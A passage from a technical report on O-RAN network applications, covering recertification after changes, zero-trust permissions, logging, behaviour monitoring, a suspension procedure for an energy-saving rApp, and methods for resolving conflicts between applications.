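A certificate covers a specific version of a product, while an operator's approval covers the use of that version on a particular network. Some changes invalidate the certificate, and others invalidate only the approval.

| Change | Effect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New code | The certificate does not cover the new version | Package checks and interface tests, plus the sandbox tests if the application's decisions could change |
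| Retrained model | The interface results stand, but the performance results lapse | Sandbox tests on scenarios the vendor has not seen, and the conflict profile |
| New platform version | The certificate covers only the old platform version | Interface tests, missing data and loss of contact |
| Newly found flaw | It depends on whether the application runs the faulty code and whether attackers are exploiting it | The tests for new code, on the corrected version |
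| New site or new neighbouring application | The certificate stands, but the operator's approval lapses | Tests on local traffic and joint tests |

In Riggio's model of the rApp life cycle, every update goes back through onboarding. The package checks should be repeated each time, but repeating every sandbox test after a spelling correction would waste weeks. The operator can instead replay the same recorded nights through both versions and compare their plans. If the plans are identical, the earlier performance results probably still apply to conditions like those. If they differ on, say, 12 cells, the reviewer can start there. The operator or the laboratory should run this comparison, because the vendor has a reason to describe every change as minor.

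A retrained model normally produces different plans from the old one, and that may be the purpose of the retraining. Its average score may improve because it saves more energy overall, even if it makes worse mistakes at the few cells that matter most. The laboratory should therefore report what the new model does at the cells where the old one was closest to failing.

Platform updates are easy to overlook because the application stays the same. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *71 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since November 2025* (2026) lists changes to the R1 notifications about available data. An rApp that cannot process the new form might miss the latest traffic counts and plan with old ones. The previous R1 release removed the text for a service that retrieves machine-learning models, so an rApp that depended on this service could fail after a platform update, even though its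 certificate was accurate when the laboratory issued it.

The tests also change between versions. Version 5 of the A1 test specification dropped some tests of how a RIC handles errors, and version 12 of the security tests dropped a section on deploying application images. The ALLIANCE describes the security changes as simplification or consolidation, so other tests may cover the same points. Still, two certificates for the same interface can be based on different tests, and an operator needs to know the versions to compare the certificates.

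Newly found flaws are the hardest case because there are now so many of them. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports over 100,000 recorded software vulnerabilities by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

Suppose the components of the energy-saving rApp had 10 newly recorded flaws in 2025 and 20 in 2026, when a new one appeared about every two and a half weeks. If each flaw voided the certificate and recertification took six weeks, the rApp would almost never have a valid one. Operators would soon learn to ignore the certificate's status, even when a flaw was serious.

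The response to a flaw in a certified application should depend on how dangerous the flaw is. If attackers are exploiting a flaw in code that the application runs, the issuer should suspend the certificate at once, and the operator should withdraw the application's permission to change the network until the flaw is fixed. If the application runs the faulty code but nobody is known to be exploiting it, the vendor should get a deadline for fixing it. If the application never runs the faulty code, the certificate can stand, although a later version might start to run that code.

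The issuer can act only if it hears about the flaw. The O-RAN ALLIANCE (2025) set up a coordinated disclosure process for O-RAN vulnerabilities in 2024, but many flaws will be in general-purpose software libraries. The contract should therefore require the vendor to tell the laboratory and the operator when it warns the authorities. The operator should not keep a vulnerable version in service merely because it is the certified one.

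### Questions to ask of any certificate

1. Does it name the application, or only the platform on which the application runs?
2. Do the version and hash match the package and the model weights that the operator would install?
3. Which interfaces did the laboratory test, and with which versions of the test specification?
4. Who wrote the requirements, who paid for the test, and does either sell a competing product?
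5. Did the application control anything during the test, or did it only send correct messages?
6. Was the network simulated, emulated or live, and how closely do its layout and traffic resemble the operator's own?
7. Which other applications were running at the same time?
8. Which tests did the laboratory leave out as inapplicable, and which did the product pass only after a change?
9. Can the operator read the full report and the measurements behind it?
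10. What has changed in the application, its model or the platform since the test?
11. Who can suspend the certificate, and how quickly would the operator find out?

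## Limiting and monitoring an application in service

Suspending a certificate does not stop the application it covers, so the energy-saving rApp would keep putting cells to sleep until the operator intervened. The operator therefore needs controls on the running application that still work if the package check missed a backdoor, the tests missed a fault, or an attacker breaks in a year later.

Most of these controls follow a principle called zero trust. The platform checks who sent each request and whether that sender has permission for the action, even when the request comes from inside the network.

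The table compares O-RAN's requirements, in the edition that ETSI published in June 2025, with the open-source platforms from O-RAN SC.

| Control | O-RAN requirement | Open-source platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each running copy | Mandatory | Missing from the near-real-time RIC in April 2026 |
| Mutual authentication | Mandatory for xApps, inconsistent for rApps | Missing from the near-real-time RIC in April 2026 |
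| Permission checks | Mandatory | Missing from the near-real-time RIC in April 2026 |
| Isolation between applications | Mandatory, but the method is open | Depends on how the operator configures Kubernetes |
| Activity logs | Mandatory for failed data reads, recommended for successful ones | The non-real-time RIC that Riggio studied does not log each data delivery |
| Comparison with past behaviour | None for an application's decisions | Missing from the non-real-time RIC that Riggio studied |
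| Withdrawal of credentials at removal | Mandatory | Unfinished in a prototype for the near-real-time RIC |

Newer versions of these requirements exist, and another 67 documents have entered approval, according to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *Inside O-RAN Specification Development Publication Trains* (2026). An operator should therefore check each row against the version in its contract.

### Knowing which copy is calling

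Two copies of the energy-saving rApp may run at the same time, for example during an update. If they share an identity, the operator cannot tell which one sent a bad command or block one without blocking the other, so each copy needs its own certificate.

In mutual authentication, both sides present a certificate and prove that they hold the matching private key. This allows the platform to identify which copy of the rApp is calling, and the rApp to verify that it has reached the real platform and not an impostor that could send it false traffic counts.

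Riggio writes that the specifications recommend mutual authentication over R1 but do not require it everywhere. ETSI's edition is ambiguous. Its clause on R1 requires support for mutual authentication, but under its clause on the non-real-time RIC, the platform merely "may support TLS", the protocol that provides it. The O-RAN ALLIANCE now lists support as mandatory. But a platform can support mutual authentication without having it switched on, so the contract should require the live platform to reject every connection without a valid certificate.

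The open-source near-real-time RIC had no such check in the spring of 2026. In *Making xApps actually secure* (2026), a developer who publishes as mdimado reported in April that any xApp could register with the platform and use it without proving its identity. The developer then built the missing procedure:

1. The xApp logs in to an identity server and receives a short-lived token.
2. It creates a pair of keys and sends the platform the token and a certificate request signed with the private key.
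3. The platform checks both, assigns the xApp a random identifier and obtains a certificate for it.
4. A gateway in front of the platform's application manager rejects any connection without a valid certificate.

In a test cluster, the gateway accepted valid certificates and rejected connections with no certificate or one from the wrong authority. The prototype cannot yet renew or revoke certificates, and no real xApp has gone through the whole procedure. If nobody has configured an identity server, the prototype skips the token check with only a warning, which is convenient for a developer but dangerous on a live network.

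The developer published the modified software under a personal account, so official releases may not include it. Commercial platforms may also differ from the open-source one. An operator can test its own platform by trying to register a harmless xApp with no certificate, with one from an unknown authority, and with one the operator has just revoked. The platform should reject all three attempts.

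### Checking each request

Once the platform has identified which copy of an application is calling, it has to determine what that copy may do. O-RAN uses OAuth 2.0, a standard in which an authorisation server issues a token describing the holder's permissions. The application attaches the token to its requests, and the platform checks the token before acting on them.

ETSI requires the near-real-time RIC to restrict which of its services an xApp can discover and which base stations it can subscribe to. Only authorised xApps may send control requests over E2, and only within a specific scope. However, ETSI's summary of security methods lists no method for authorising time-critical messages such as those for E2, so the operator should ask the platform vendor how it enforces the E2 rule.

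The energy-saving rApp's permissions might allow it to read traffic counts, energy use, alarms and hourly handover totals, and to submit sleep plans for an approved list of cells. The operator would probably also want to limit it to one plan a day, sent in the afternoon. A token that identifies the rApp and its permissions does not enforce that schedule by itself. The O-RAN ALLIANCE, in its zero-trust study, treats contextual information beyond identity as outside the scope of its specifications, so the operator or platform vendor has to add rules about time and frequency.

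The same study reports that, as of the March 2026 release, O-RAN's specifications had reached "Initial", the second of four levels in CISA's zero-trust maturity model. This rating applies to the specifications, and a platform that implements them poorly could still be easy to attack.

Riggio estimates that checking a token adds 2 to 10 milliseconds to each request, depending on whether the platform checks it locally or queries a remote server. This delay is negligible for an rApp that plans whole nights, but the slower check could use up all the time available to an xApp with a 10-millisecond control loop.

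A platform that uses the faster check, which covers only the token's signature and expiry date, will keep accepting a token after the authorisation server has withdrawn it. If tokens last an hour, a suspended rApp could keep sending commands for up to an hour. The operator should use short-lived tokens or have the platform check every request against a list of blocked applications. In 2025 the ALLIANCE added requirements for preset expiry times on authorisation decisions, which help to limit this delay.

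Operators also need to remove unused permissions regularly. Riggio recommends reviewing permissions at least every quarter and whenever an application changes version or function. If the logs show that the energy-saving rApp has not used a permission for three months, the operator can remove that permission and see whether the vendor objects.

### How much a narrow permission protects

Riggio used an emulated network to test the effect of data permissions. He ran an older version (release G) of the open-source non-real-time RIC on one server and generated network measurements from public recordings of 4G drive tests. An adversarial rApp then collected data for 24 hours with three sets of permissions. He repeated the experiment ten times.

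| Permissions | Data the rApp could read | Average time to reconstruct movement patterns | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Load of each cell | Not within 24 hours | None |
| Moderate | Load and handover records | 14.3 hours | 12.1–16.5 hours |
| Broad | All available measurements, including summaries of phones' behaviour | 4.7 hours | 3.9–5.5 hours |

The result for minimal permissions follows from the experiment's design. Riggio built the movement pattern from handover data, which the minimal permissions excluded, so he treated reconstruction as infeasible. The experiment does not show whether an attacker could infer movement from cell loads alone, for example by seeing the load rise in one cell after another as a crowd leaves a stadium.

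The "movement pattern" is a table of the share of handovers that succeeded in each cell during each hour, so it is also less personal than it sounds. Riggio describes an attacker who combines network data with commercial location data to follow individuals, but did not test this.

His measure of success was lenient too. He counted a pattern as reconstructed when its cosine similarity to the true one reached 0.85. Cosine similarity compares the proportions of two lists of numbers, and lists of positive numbers tend to score highly. If half the entries in the true table are 0.9 and half are 0.5, a guess that puts the same number everywhere scores 0.96, although it contains no information about where or when people move. Riggio does not report how such a guess would score on his data.

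The exact times are therefore a poor guide to how quickly an attacker could track customers on a real network. The case for narrow permissions doesn't depend on these times, because an attacker who takes over an application cannot copy data that the platform never sent it.

The energy-saving rApp falls between the minimal and moderate profiles because the operator replaced its access to individual handover records with hourly totals for each pair of cells. Small totals can still reveal something about individuals. If only one phone moves between two cells on the business park at three in the morning, that hour's total describes one person. The platform could report every total below 10 as "fewer than 10", which would make little difference to a plan for saving energy.

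### Keeping applications apart

Permission checks protect only the routes that pass through the platform, so the operator also has to stop applications from contacting one another directly.

ETSI's edition does contain some binding isolation requirements, although Riggio writes that O-RAN has none. The ETSI text requires "strict isolation" of applications' data in storage, in use and in transit. Applications must authenticate each other before communicating, and the cloud platform must be able to restrict traffic between them. Riggio is right that the text leaves the technical method to the vendor, so two platforms could both claim compliance and offer very different protection.

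He recommends three layers of protection. The operating system should limit which operations each container can request, using tools such as SELinux or AppArmor. Containers should share as little storage as possible. The network should block all traffic between applications except connections the operator has explicitly allowed.

The same default should apply to traffic leaving the platform. A rule that lets the energy-saving rApp connect only to R1 would stop an attacker inside it from sending its data to an outside server, even if nobody had noticed the break-in. The rule would also block the rApp from reaching any part of itself that the vendor runs in its own cloud, so the operator has to decide before admission whether to allow that connection.

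The main difficulty is finding out which connections are legitimate. Vendors may not have documented them all, and blocking an undocumented one can stop an application from working. The operator can record connections in the sandbox, ask the vendor to explain each one, and switch on blocking before the live trial.

Riggio notes that expired certificates have caused serious outages in other systems that use Kubernetes. If the energy-saving rApp's certificate expired at two in the morning, the rApp could no longer send the platform requests to wake cells. Certificates should renew automatically, and the cells should wake on time even if renewal fails.

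### What the logs should contain

ETSI requires a separate security log for each xApp and rApp. Entries must include the time, the network address and the entity that caused the event. The operator must store the logs centrally, protect them from tampering and restrict who can read them.

The logging requirements are weakest for successful access to data. Platforms "shall" log failed attempts to read files and databases, but only "should" log successful ones, and an attacker inside an authorised rApp would produce almost only successful reads. Another clause requires logs of transactions that accounts carry out successfully, which might cover data deliveries on a strict reading. To remove the doubt, the operator should require in the contract a record of every delivery, including the recipient, the type of data and the cells it covers.

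The log needs more detail for changes to the network than for reads. For each command from the energy-saving rApp, it should contain the old setting, the new setting, the version of the model that chose the new setting, and confirmation from the base station. Without the old setting, staff cannot reliably reverse the change. The open-source policy service that Riggio studied uses the same type of request to create a policy and to modify one, so its log would also need to record whether an earlier policy existed.

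### Noticing a change in behaviour

Logs help after an incident, but the operator also wants to detect one as it happens. A monitor can compare an application's recent commands with a baseline, a record of its normal behaviour. In Riggio's emulation of altered A1 policies, short observation windows missed subtle changes in behaviour that longer ones caught. But longer windows delay the alarm, and bad commands remain in force in the meantime.

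Storage is a minor obstacle. An application that sends one policy a second produces

60 × 60 × 24 = 86,400 records a day

or 864,000 over a ten-day baseline. (Riggio's text gives 864,000 as the daily figure.) If each record takes up 1 kilobyte, ten such applications need less than 9 gigabytes. The energy-saving rApp has the opposite problem. It sends one plan a night, so after ten days the monitor has only ten plans from which to learn what is normal.

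False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose a monitor checks ten applications every five minutes, or 2,880 checks a day. If 1 percent of the checks on normal behaviour raise an alarm, staff will receive about 29 false alarms a day and soon stop investigating them. Making the monitor less sensitive might reduce the rate to 0.1 percent, or about three a day, but the monitor would then miss smaller changes. Waiting for two alarms in a row also helps, though less than it may seem, because an event such as a trade fair that makes one check look abnormal will probably do the same to the next.

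One solution is to use two thresholds, so that a moderate deviation leads to a review the next working day and a large one suspends the application at once. The second threshold should depend on how much harm suspension would do. If the energy-saving rApp would have saved half a kilowatt at each of 300 cells for eight hours, a night without it uses an extra 1,200 kilowatt-hours, which cost $180 at 15 cents each. That is little enough for the operator to suspend it on weak evidence. Suspending an application that keeps a crowded stadium's network usable should require stronger evidence, because a mistaken suspension could itself cut off customers.

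Some checks can be made without statistics. For example, the platform should reject any plan that includes a cell outside the approved list, because such a plan is always wrong. ETSI requires the near-real-time RIC to make similar checks on A1 policies by verifying their format, values and rate of arrival, and to log any failure. These checks would stop a flood of policies but not a harmful policy with permitted values.

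ETSI also requires the SMO to keep a baseline of each application's configuration and compare it regularly with the current one. This can reveal a changed setting, but not that the same settings now lead to different decisions. ETSI requires the application itself to compare its use of computing resources with its quota and send an alarm if they don't match. An application with a memory leak might report the problem, but a malicious one may not, so the operator should take these measurements from the cloud platform.

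### A probation period

Riggio proposes a monitored probation period for new rApps, which would give the monitor a baseline and limit the damage from early mistakes. He reports that O-RAN's specifications do not address such a period, so the operator has to design its own.

For the energy-saving rApp, probation can begin with the live trial on three cells. The platform then extends the list of permitted cells in stages. Before moving on, the operator could require four normal weeks, one unusually busy night and one failure of a neighbouring site, which it can arrange. A fixed number of days is a poor criterion because a quiet month may contain nothing that tests the rApp. Until the requirements are met, an engineer approves each afternoon's plan before the SMO carries it out.

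Probation is weak protection against deliberate sabotage, because dormant code like that in Riggio's scenario can stay inactive until probation ends. The limits on cells and data should therefore stay afterwards, and only the daily approval by an engineer should end.

If the monitor keeps updating its baseline, an application that changes slowly enough will always look normal, but if the baseline never changes, ordinary growth in traffic will eventually trigger alarms. The operator can keep both a recent baseline and the original from probation, and ask the vendor to explain any large difference between them. A new version or a retrained model should go through its own, shorter probation.

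### Suspending the energy-saving rApp

ETSI's rules on the application life cycle cover packages, updates and decommissioning, but include no procedure for suspension. This is a serious omission for software that controls a live network, because stopping an application does not undo the changes it has made to the network.

Suppose a monitor raises a serious alarm at two in the morning, when the rApp has put 120 cells to sleep. The engineer on duty should be able to suspend it without asking the vendor or a manager, in this order:

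1. **Block new commands.** The platform rejects all further requests from the rApp to change the network. The program itself keeps running for now, because deleting its container could destroy evidence. If an attacker may control it, the engineer also cuts its data deliveries and network connections.
2. **Cancel what is waiting.** The SMO discards the rest of the night's plan. It also deletes any A1 policies that the rApp created, since these would otherwise stay in force.
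3. **Hold other applications back.** The throughput rApp may not change the state of the affected cells until they are awake, although it can carry on elsewhere.
4. **Wake the cells.** The SMO works from the operator's own record of changes, because the rApp's record may be wrong. It starts with any cell that provides the only coverage somewhere, then wakes those with the busiest neighbours, and finally the rest in small groups.
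5. **Check the result.** Staff confirm from power use and traffic that each cell is transmitting. They also check service in places with weak coverage, such as the basement on the business park.
6. **Withdraw the credentials.** The operator revokes the rApp's certificate and tokens, saves the logs and a copy of the container, and informs the vendor. It also checks whether the event has to be reported to the authorities.

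If the alarm comes at three in the afternoon, no cells are asleep, and the engineer can skip the third and fourth steps.

When the application is suspended, the network first keeps every cell awake, which wastes some energy but needs no prediction. If the suspension lasts for weeks, the operator can switch to a fixed rule that puts a cell to sleep after 15 minutes of low use, but only if its neighbours cover the same area. The throughput rApp should not take over, because nobody has tested it for this job.

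The fallback must not depend on the rApp, its certificate or its vendor's cloud. Ideally it should not depend on the SMO either, because an attacker in the management plane could block the wake-up commands. Where the equipment allows it, each sleep command should include a wake-up time that the base station enforces itself. Staff can test this by disconnecting one sleeping cell from the SMO and checking that it wakes on time in the morning.

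The rApp should return only after someone has found the cause. If the alarm was false, the operator can issue new credentials and restore the old permissions. If the vendor has changed the program or the model, the new version goes back through the package checks, the relevant tests and probation.

### Rolling back and removing

The operator may prefer to reinstall the previous version while the vendor repairs the new one. This can conflict with the protection against attackers who reinstall vulnerable versions. The platform should therefore accept an old version only when two authorised staff approve it. Before approving it, they should check its component list for flaws discovered since it was last in service.

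An old version of an application may no longer work with the current platform. In July 2026, for example, the ALLIANCE updated the R1 data access service to a second version. The operator should keep the last approved program with its model weights and settings, and test them together after every platform update. If that test fails, the fallback is to keep all cells awake.

Permanent removal begins with the same steps as suspension, because the cells must be awake before the rApp is removed. ETSI then requires the operator to revoke everything that let the application prove its identity or use the platform, including certificates, tokens and identifiers. It also requires a report on the removal. Archiving the old software and data is only recommended, but an operator that may later have to explain an outage has good reason to do it.

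Data that the rApp sent to the vendor's cloud may still be there, and only the contract can require the vendor to delete it. The operator should also keep watching for attempts to use the revoked credentials. An attempt means that a copy of the rApp is still running somewhere or that somebody has stolen its keys.

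## Resolving conflicts in the live network

Suspension is for applications that misbehave. When two sound applications make conflicting requests, the operator usually wants to keep both applications running, so the platform has to select which request takes effect.

### Giving one application priority

In the simplest method, the operator ranks the applications in advance. When two commands conflict, the platform carries out the one from the higher-ranked application and rejects the other.

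The platform needs a guard between the applications and the base stations to enforce the ranking. *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* describes a guard that compares every E2 control message with the commands already in force and requires no changes to the xApps. The guard cannot stop xApp commands that bypass the platform's messaging layer, so the operator has to block that route first.

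Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, tested this design over real radio at an OTIC near Washington, D.C. One base station served three phones in two slices, and two xApps divided its PRBs between the slices every 10 seconds. One xApp always split them equally. The other favoured slice A according to its share of the phones:

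share of PRBs for slice A = (share of phones in slice A + 1/2) / 2

With one phone in each slice, the formula gave 50 percent, so the two xApps' settings matched. After a minute, a third phone joined slice A, and the formula gave (2/3 + 1/2) / 2 ≈ 58 percent. From then on, the xApps kept overwriting each other's settings.

The standard deviation of the phones' download speeds averaged 2.96 megabits per second in ten runs without the guard and 0.65 in ten runs where the guard rejected the equal-split xApp, a reduction of 78 percent. Average speed also rose, from 14.2 to 15.1 megabits per second, but individual runs varied by much more than that, so the increase may be due to chance.

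The trial shows that a guard can intercept live commands and stop this kind of conflict. It is weaker evidence that ranking is a good way to resolve conflicts, because switching off the lower-ranked xApp would probably have made the network just as stable. Sultana and colleagues did not report how much delay the guard added.

### Limits that no application can override

Ranking applications does not protect customers from a bad command by the top-ranked one. *xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a guard to which xApps submit only targets, not commands. A target might be a minimum speed for some users or an energy cap for a cell. The guard then works out one command for the base stations.

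That command must respect physical limits, such as maximum power, and the operator's own rules, such as a guaranteed speed for protected users. Only the xApps' targets can give way. The guard starts with the highest priority class and minimises

V = Σ β × (shortfall)²

where β is the weight of each target. It then keeps V at that minimum while it does the same for the next class. Squaring spreads an unavoidable shortfall across several targets. With equal weights, two targets missed by 2 megabits per second each contribute 8 to V, whereas one missed by 4 contributes 16. Afterwards, the guard reports which targets it relaxed and which limits stood in the way.

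If the calculation takes too long, the guard uses a command it has already verified. This can be the previous command, if it still respects the limits, or a conservative default.

Xia and colleagues simulated four cells with 20 users and corrupted the xApps' proposals to varying degrees. Their guard kept every decision within the physical limits and met every speed guarantee. A simpler guard that only scaled commands back to the physical limits left at least one protected user below the guaranteed speed in 65 to 92 percent of decisions. Range checks on A1 policies can also leave protected users below their guaranteed speeds.

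The researchers also tested the guard over the air, with one cell and four 5G devices. It had 100 milliseconds for each of 540 decisions and typically took 13. In 58 cases it finished too late, and in another 33 it finished on time but without a verified result. The fallback covered all 91 cases, about one decision in six. In a simulated network of six cells and 30 users, only 71 percent of full calculations finished within a second. An operator with hundreds of cells would probably have to divide them among several guards, which would need a way to settle conflicts at their borders.

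The perfect safety record also depends on the guard's model of the network, which assumes that a safe command always exists. The researchers excluded simulated networks that could not deliver the guaranteed speeds. On a real network, a failed site could leave no command that satisfies every rule, so the operator also has to decide which rule to relax first.

### Finding a value that suits both

Two applications may ask for different settings and still both be satisfied with something in between. In *QACM* (2024), Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz look for the value of a shared parameter that meets the most service targets. In simplified form, the objective is

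p* = argmax over p of Σᵢ wᵢ × 1[predicted KPIᵢ(p) meets targetᵢ]

The term in square brackets is 1 if application i would meet its target at value p, and 0 otherwise. The operator sets the weights wᵢ. Suppose an energy-saving application requests 5 watts of transmission power but meets its target at anything up to 20, and a throughput application requests 40 but meets its target at 15 or more. Any value from 15 to 20 satisfies both, whereas a ranking would select 5 or 40.

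If no value meets both targets, the method favors the one with the higher weight, which amounts to ranking them. This form only checks whether each target is met, so it treats a target missed by 1 percent the same as one missed by 50 percent.

The method also needs predictions for settings that the network is not using. One source is a digital twin, a simulation that the operator keeps in step with the live network. The twin can be wrong, however, and Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026), in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, allow for this. They study an energy-saving xApp that asks for low power and a throughput xApp that asks for high power in the same cell. Their guard has 21 options, from one request to the other, and scores each as

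U = throughput − w × power

where w is the importance the operator gives to energy. The twin predicts U for every option, the guard applies the best one, and the network reveals the true U for that option. The guard then updates a running average of the twin's errors:

new average = 0.7 × old average + 0.3 × latest error

The guard follows the twin while the average error is below 1, and otherwise returns to the option that has scored best on the live network so far. If the twin starts out perfect, a constant error of 4 triggers the switch after one step, and a constant error of 1.5 triggers it after four.

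The researchers simulated seven cells with 42 phones and made the twin increasingly wrong about the power of the neighbouring cells. The table gives each method's average loss on a scale from 0 (the best option) to 1 (the worst).

| Method | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Twin, with the error check | 0.017 |
| Always follow the energy-saving xApp | 0.046 |
| Meet the most targets, as in *QACM* | 0.046 |
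| Always choose the midpoint | 0.053 |
| Twin, without the error check | 0.159 |
| Always follow the throughput xApp | 0.665 |

Relying on an unchecked digital twin gave worse results than always obeying the energy-saving xApp. The throughput xApp did so badly partly because raising a cell's power increases interference with its neighbours, so the xApp's requests could reduce throughput across the seven cells. An operator that ranked this xApp first because customers care about speed might have slowed the network.

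These scores favour methods designed to maximise U. The *QACM*-style method met both of the study's service targets every time, while the checked twin met 74 percent of them. The test conditions also favoured the error check. The researchers chose its threshold using the same runs they evaluated it on, the twin was perfect during a warm-up period, and the live network never changed. Conditions on a real network do change, so the best setting at three in the morning may be a poor one to return to at rush hour.

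### Making applications wait

Conflicts between rApps have received less study than those between xApps. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) shows how two reasonable rApps can make a network oscillate, though neither did so alone. One protects a slice that needs short delays by giving it more PRBs. The other detects unused capacity and lowers the total number of PRBs the cell may use. Delays then rise, the first rApp asks for more PRBs, and the cycle continues.

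Part of the cause is that an rApp that does not yet have data on the effect of its last change makes the same change again and overshoots. Natanzi and Tang's guard, AURA, therefore accepts a change only if the result respects fixed limits, the same parameter has not changed too recently, and the change is large enough to matter. When proposals conflict, AURA puts restoring service guarantees first, raising throughput second, and saving energy last.

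The minimum wait must be longer than the time a change takes to show up in the measurements. If traffic counts arrive every 15 minutes and a change takes up to 5 minutes to apply, the wait must exceed 20 minutes.

On a 5G software network with a simulated radio link, AURA reduced the recurring swings from 8.4 to 0.4 PRBs. The other slice fell short of its required throughput 40 to 55 percent of the time without AURA and 0.3 percent of the time with it. The protected slice met its delay target no more often than before, so AURA ended the conflict without advancing the first rApp's goal.

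Natanzi and Tang also give a proof sketch that the network stabilizes under AURA. The sketch assumes that the guard rejects any change that would worsen a more important objective. But the limits they list are on PRBs, not measured delay, so a change could satisfy them and still increase delay.

A minimum wait also limits how often a cell can switch. *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (2026) gives the maximum number of changes in L time slots when successive changes are at least T slots apart:

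changes ≤ ⌈L / T⌉, and switch-offs ≤ ⌈changes / 2⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. A nine-hour night has 36 quarter-hour slots. If a cell must wait at least two hours (8 slots) between changes, it can change state at most 5 times and switch off at most 3 times, whatever the applications request.

The operator should not let applications adjust this wait. *Agentic Open RAN* (2026) keeps minimum waits, limits on repeated changes and network-wide budgets outside the A1 policies that an rApp can tune. The rApp checks all three before it publishes a policy, and the xApps check them again before acting.

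A strict two-hour wait can also keep a cell asleep when people need it, for example if a neighbouring site fails ten minutes after the cell goes to sleep. For cell sleep, the wait should therefore apply only after a cell wakes. The cell could then switch off up to 5 times a night instead of 3, but it could wake at any time.

### The energy-saving rApp under two rules

For example, the energy-saving rApp can put a cell near the business park to sleep because neighbouring cells cover the same area. It plans for the cell to sleep from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m., which cuts power use by half a kilowatt. If the cell slept during a trade fair, visitors would push speeds in the neighbouring cells below the operator's target of 5 megabits per second until 11 p.m. On an ordinary night, speeds drop slightly when the cell goes to sleep but stay well above the target. New measurements arrive every 15 minutes.

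Suppose the network uses fixed priority and the throughput rApp ranks first. It reacts to any drop in speed, so it wakes the cell at 9:15 on both nights, and nothing triggers it to withdraw its request before morning.

The alternative is to meet as many targets as possible and to wait two hours after waking a cell before putting it back to sleep. The energy-saving rApp's target is a sleeping cell, and the throughput rApp's is 5 megabits per second. On the ordinary night, a sleeping cell meets both targets, so it stays asleep. During the fair, sleeping and waking each meet one target, but the operator has given speed more weight, so the cell wakes at 9:15. It goes back to sleep at 11:15, after the visitors have left.

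| Night | Rule | Time asleep | Energy saved | Time below the speed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade fair | Throughput rApp first | 15 minutes | 0.1 kWh | 15 minutes |
| Trade fair | Most targets, with a wait | 7 hours | 3.5 kWh | 15 minutes |
| Ordinary | Throughput rApp first | 15 minutes | 0.1 kWh | None |
| Ordinary | Most targets, with a wait | 9 hours | 4.5 kWh | None |

Ranking the energy-saving rApp first would save 4.5 kWh on both nights but leave visitors with slow service for two hours.

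Meeting the most targets is better here, but it relies on a prediction at 11:15 that the neighbouring cells can carry the traffic without this one. Fixed priority needs no prediction, so it is a sensible fallback when measurements are missing, provided the application that keeps cells awake ranks first.

### Deciding whether to intervene at all

Some conflicts end by themselves, and intervening has costs. It takes computing time, adds messages and delay, and may block a useful command. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN*, estimate the loss if the guard does nothing:

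L = s × δ × (1 + 0.35ρ + 0.25ω + 0.40κ + 0.25λ) × (1 + 0.18h − 0.12b)

Here s is a severity score from profiles like PACIFISTA's, δ is the relative drop in the affected KPIs, ρ describes how long the drop has lasted, ω is the share of cells or slices affected, κ is the importance of the KPI, and λ is the load on the control system. All six run from 0 to 1. h counts earlier conflicts that did harm, b counts those that resolved themselves, and the final bracket must stay between 0 and 2.

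The net benefit of a remedy is

U = ηL − ξu − C

where η is the share of the loss that the remedy removes, u is the uncertainty, ξ is the penalty for uncertainty, and C is the cost. The guard intervenes if U is above 0.18 and u is no higher than 0.70. It leaves the conflict alone if U is below −0.02. Otherwise it waits and checks again, but after two postponements it has to act.

For example, suppose s = 0.6, ρ = 0.8, ω = 0.2, κ = 0.9, λ = 0.4, h = 1 and b = 0. The two brackets are then 1.79 and 1.18. For *QACM* as the remedy for a direct conflict, the study uses η = 0.88 and ξ = 0.05. With assumed values of u = 0.3 and C = 0.20, the decision depends on the drop in the KPI:

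| Drop in KPI (δ) | Expected loss (L) | Net benefit (U) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.34 | Intervene |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.01 | Wait |
| 10% | 0.13 | −0.10 | Leave alone |

In 30 simulated runs with four xApps, the guard intervened in about 20 percent of conflicts, postponed 67 percent and left 13 percent alone. Its average benefit per intervention was 3.9 times that of a guard that always intervened. But averaged over all conflicts, the guard scored 0.027, while always intervening scored 0.034 and intervening whenever U was positive scored 0.047. The guard made almost half of its interventions only because it had run out of postponements. All these scores come from the formula, so they do not show that customers would get better service.

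The formula also underestimates the loss from conflicts that the profiles missed. Because it multiplies everything by s, such a conflict gets an expected loss near zero, however much the KPI has dropped. An operator should add a rule that any large drop in an important KPI triggers a response regardless of s.

In a second version, described in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, the same researchers (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) predict the affected KPI and use past prediction errors to put a margin around the prediction. The guard lets the commands through if the whole range is acceptable and intervenes if none of it is. If only part of the range is acceptable, the guard holds back the risky command for up to two control cycles.

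In their example, a coverage xApp requests 1 decibel more power while an energy-saving xApp requests 1 decibel less. Received signal power must stay above −95 dBm, and 95 percent of past errors were within 3.36 decibels. The guard therefore allows both commands at −91.64 dBm or above, intervenes below −98.36 dBm, and waits in between.

This version was tested in a closed loop, where each decision affected the simulated network of 13 base stations and 117 phones:

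| Method | Throughput (megabits per second) | Radio energy (joules) | Decisions with the signal below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 68.4 | 4,513 | 92.8% |
| Coverage xApp always first | 76.8 | 4,426 | 78.5% |
| Confidence-based triage | 80.2 | 4,396 | 58.2% |

The triage did best on all three measures, but the signal was still too weak in more than half of the decisions. It is also unclear why a method that blocks every power cut produced weak signals more often than one that allows some cuts, so the result needs repeating.

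The headline claim of 30 percent fewer interventions also leaves out the commands that the triage held back. In the run the researchers examined, fixed priority intervened in 400 conflicts and the triage in 280, but the triage held back commands in another 101. Counting those, it interfered with the xApps' commands in 381 cases, only about 5 percent fewer than fixed priority.

### When applications misreport their interests

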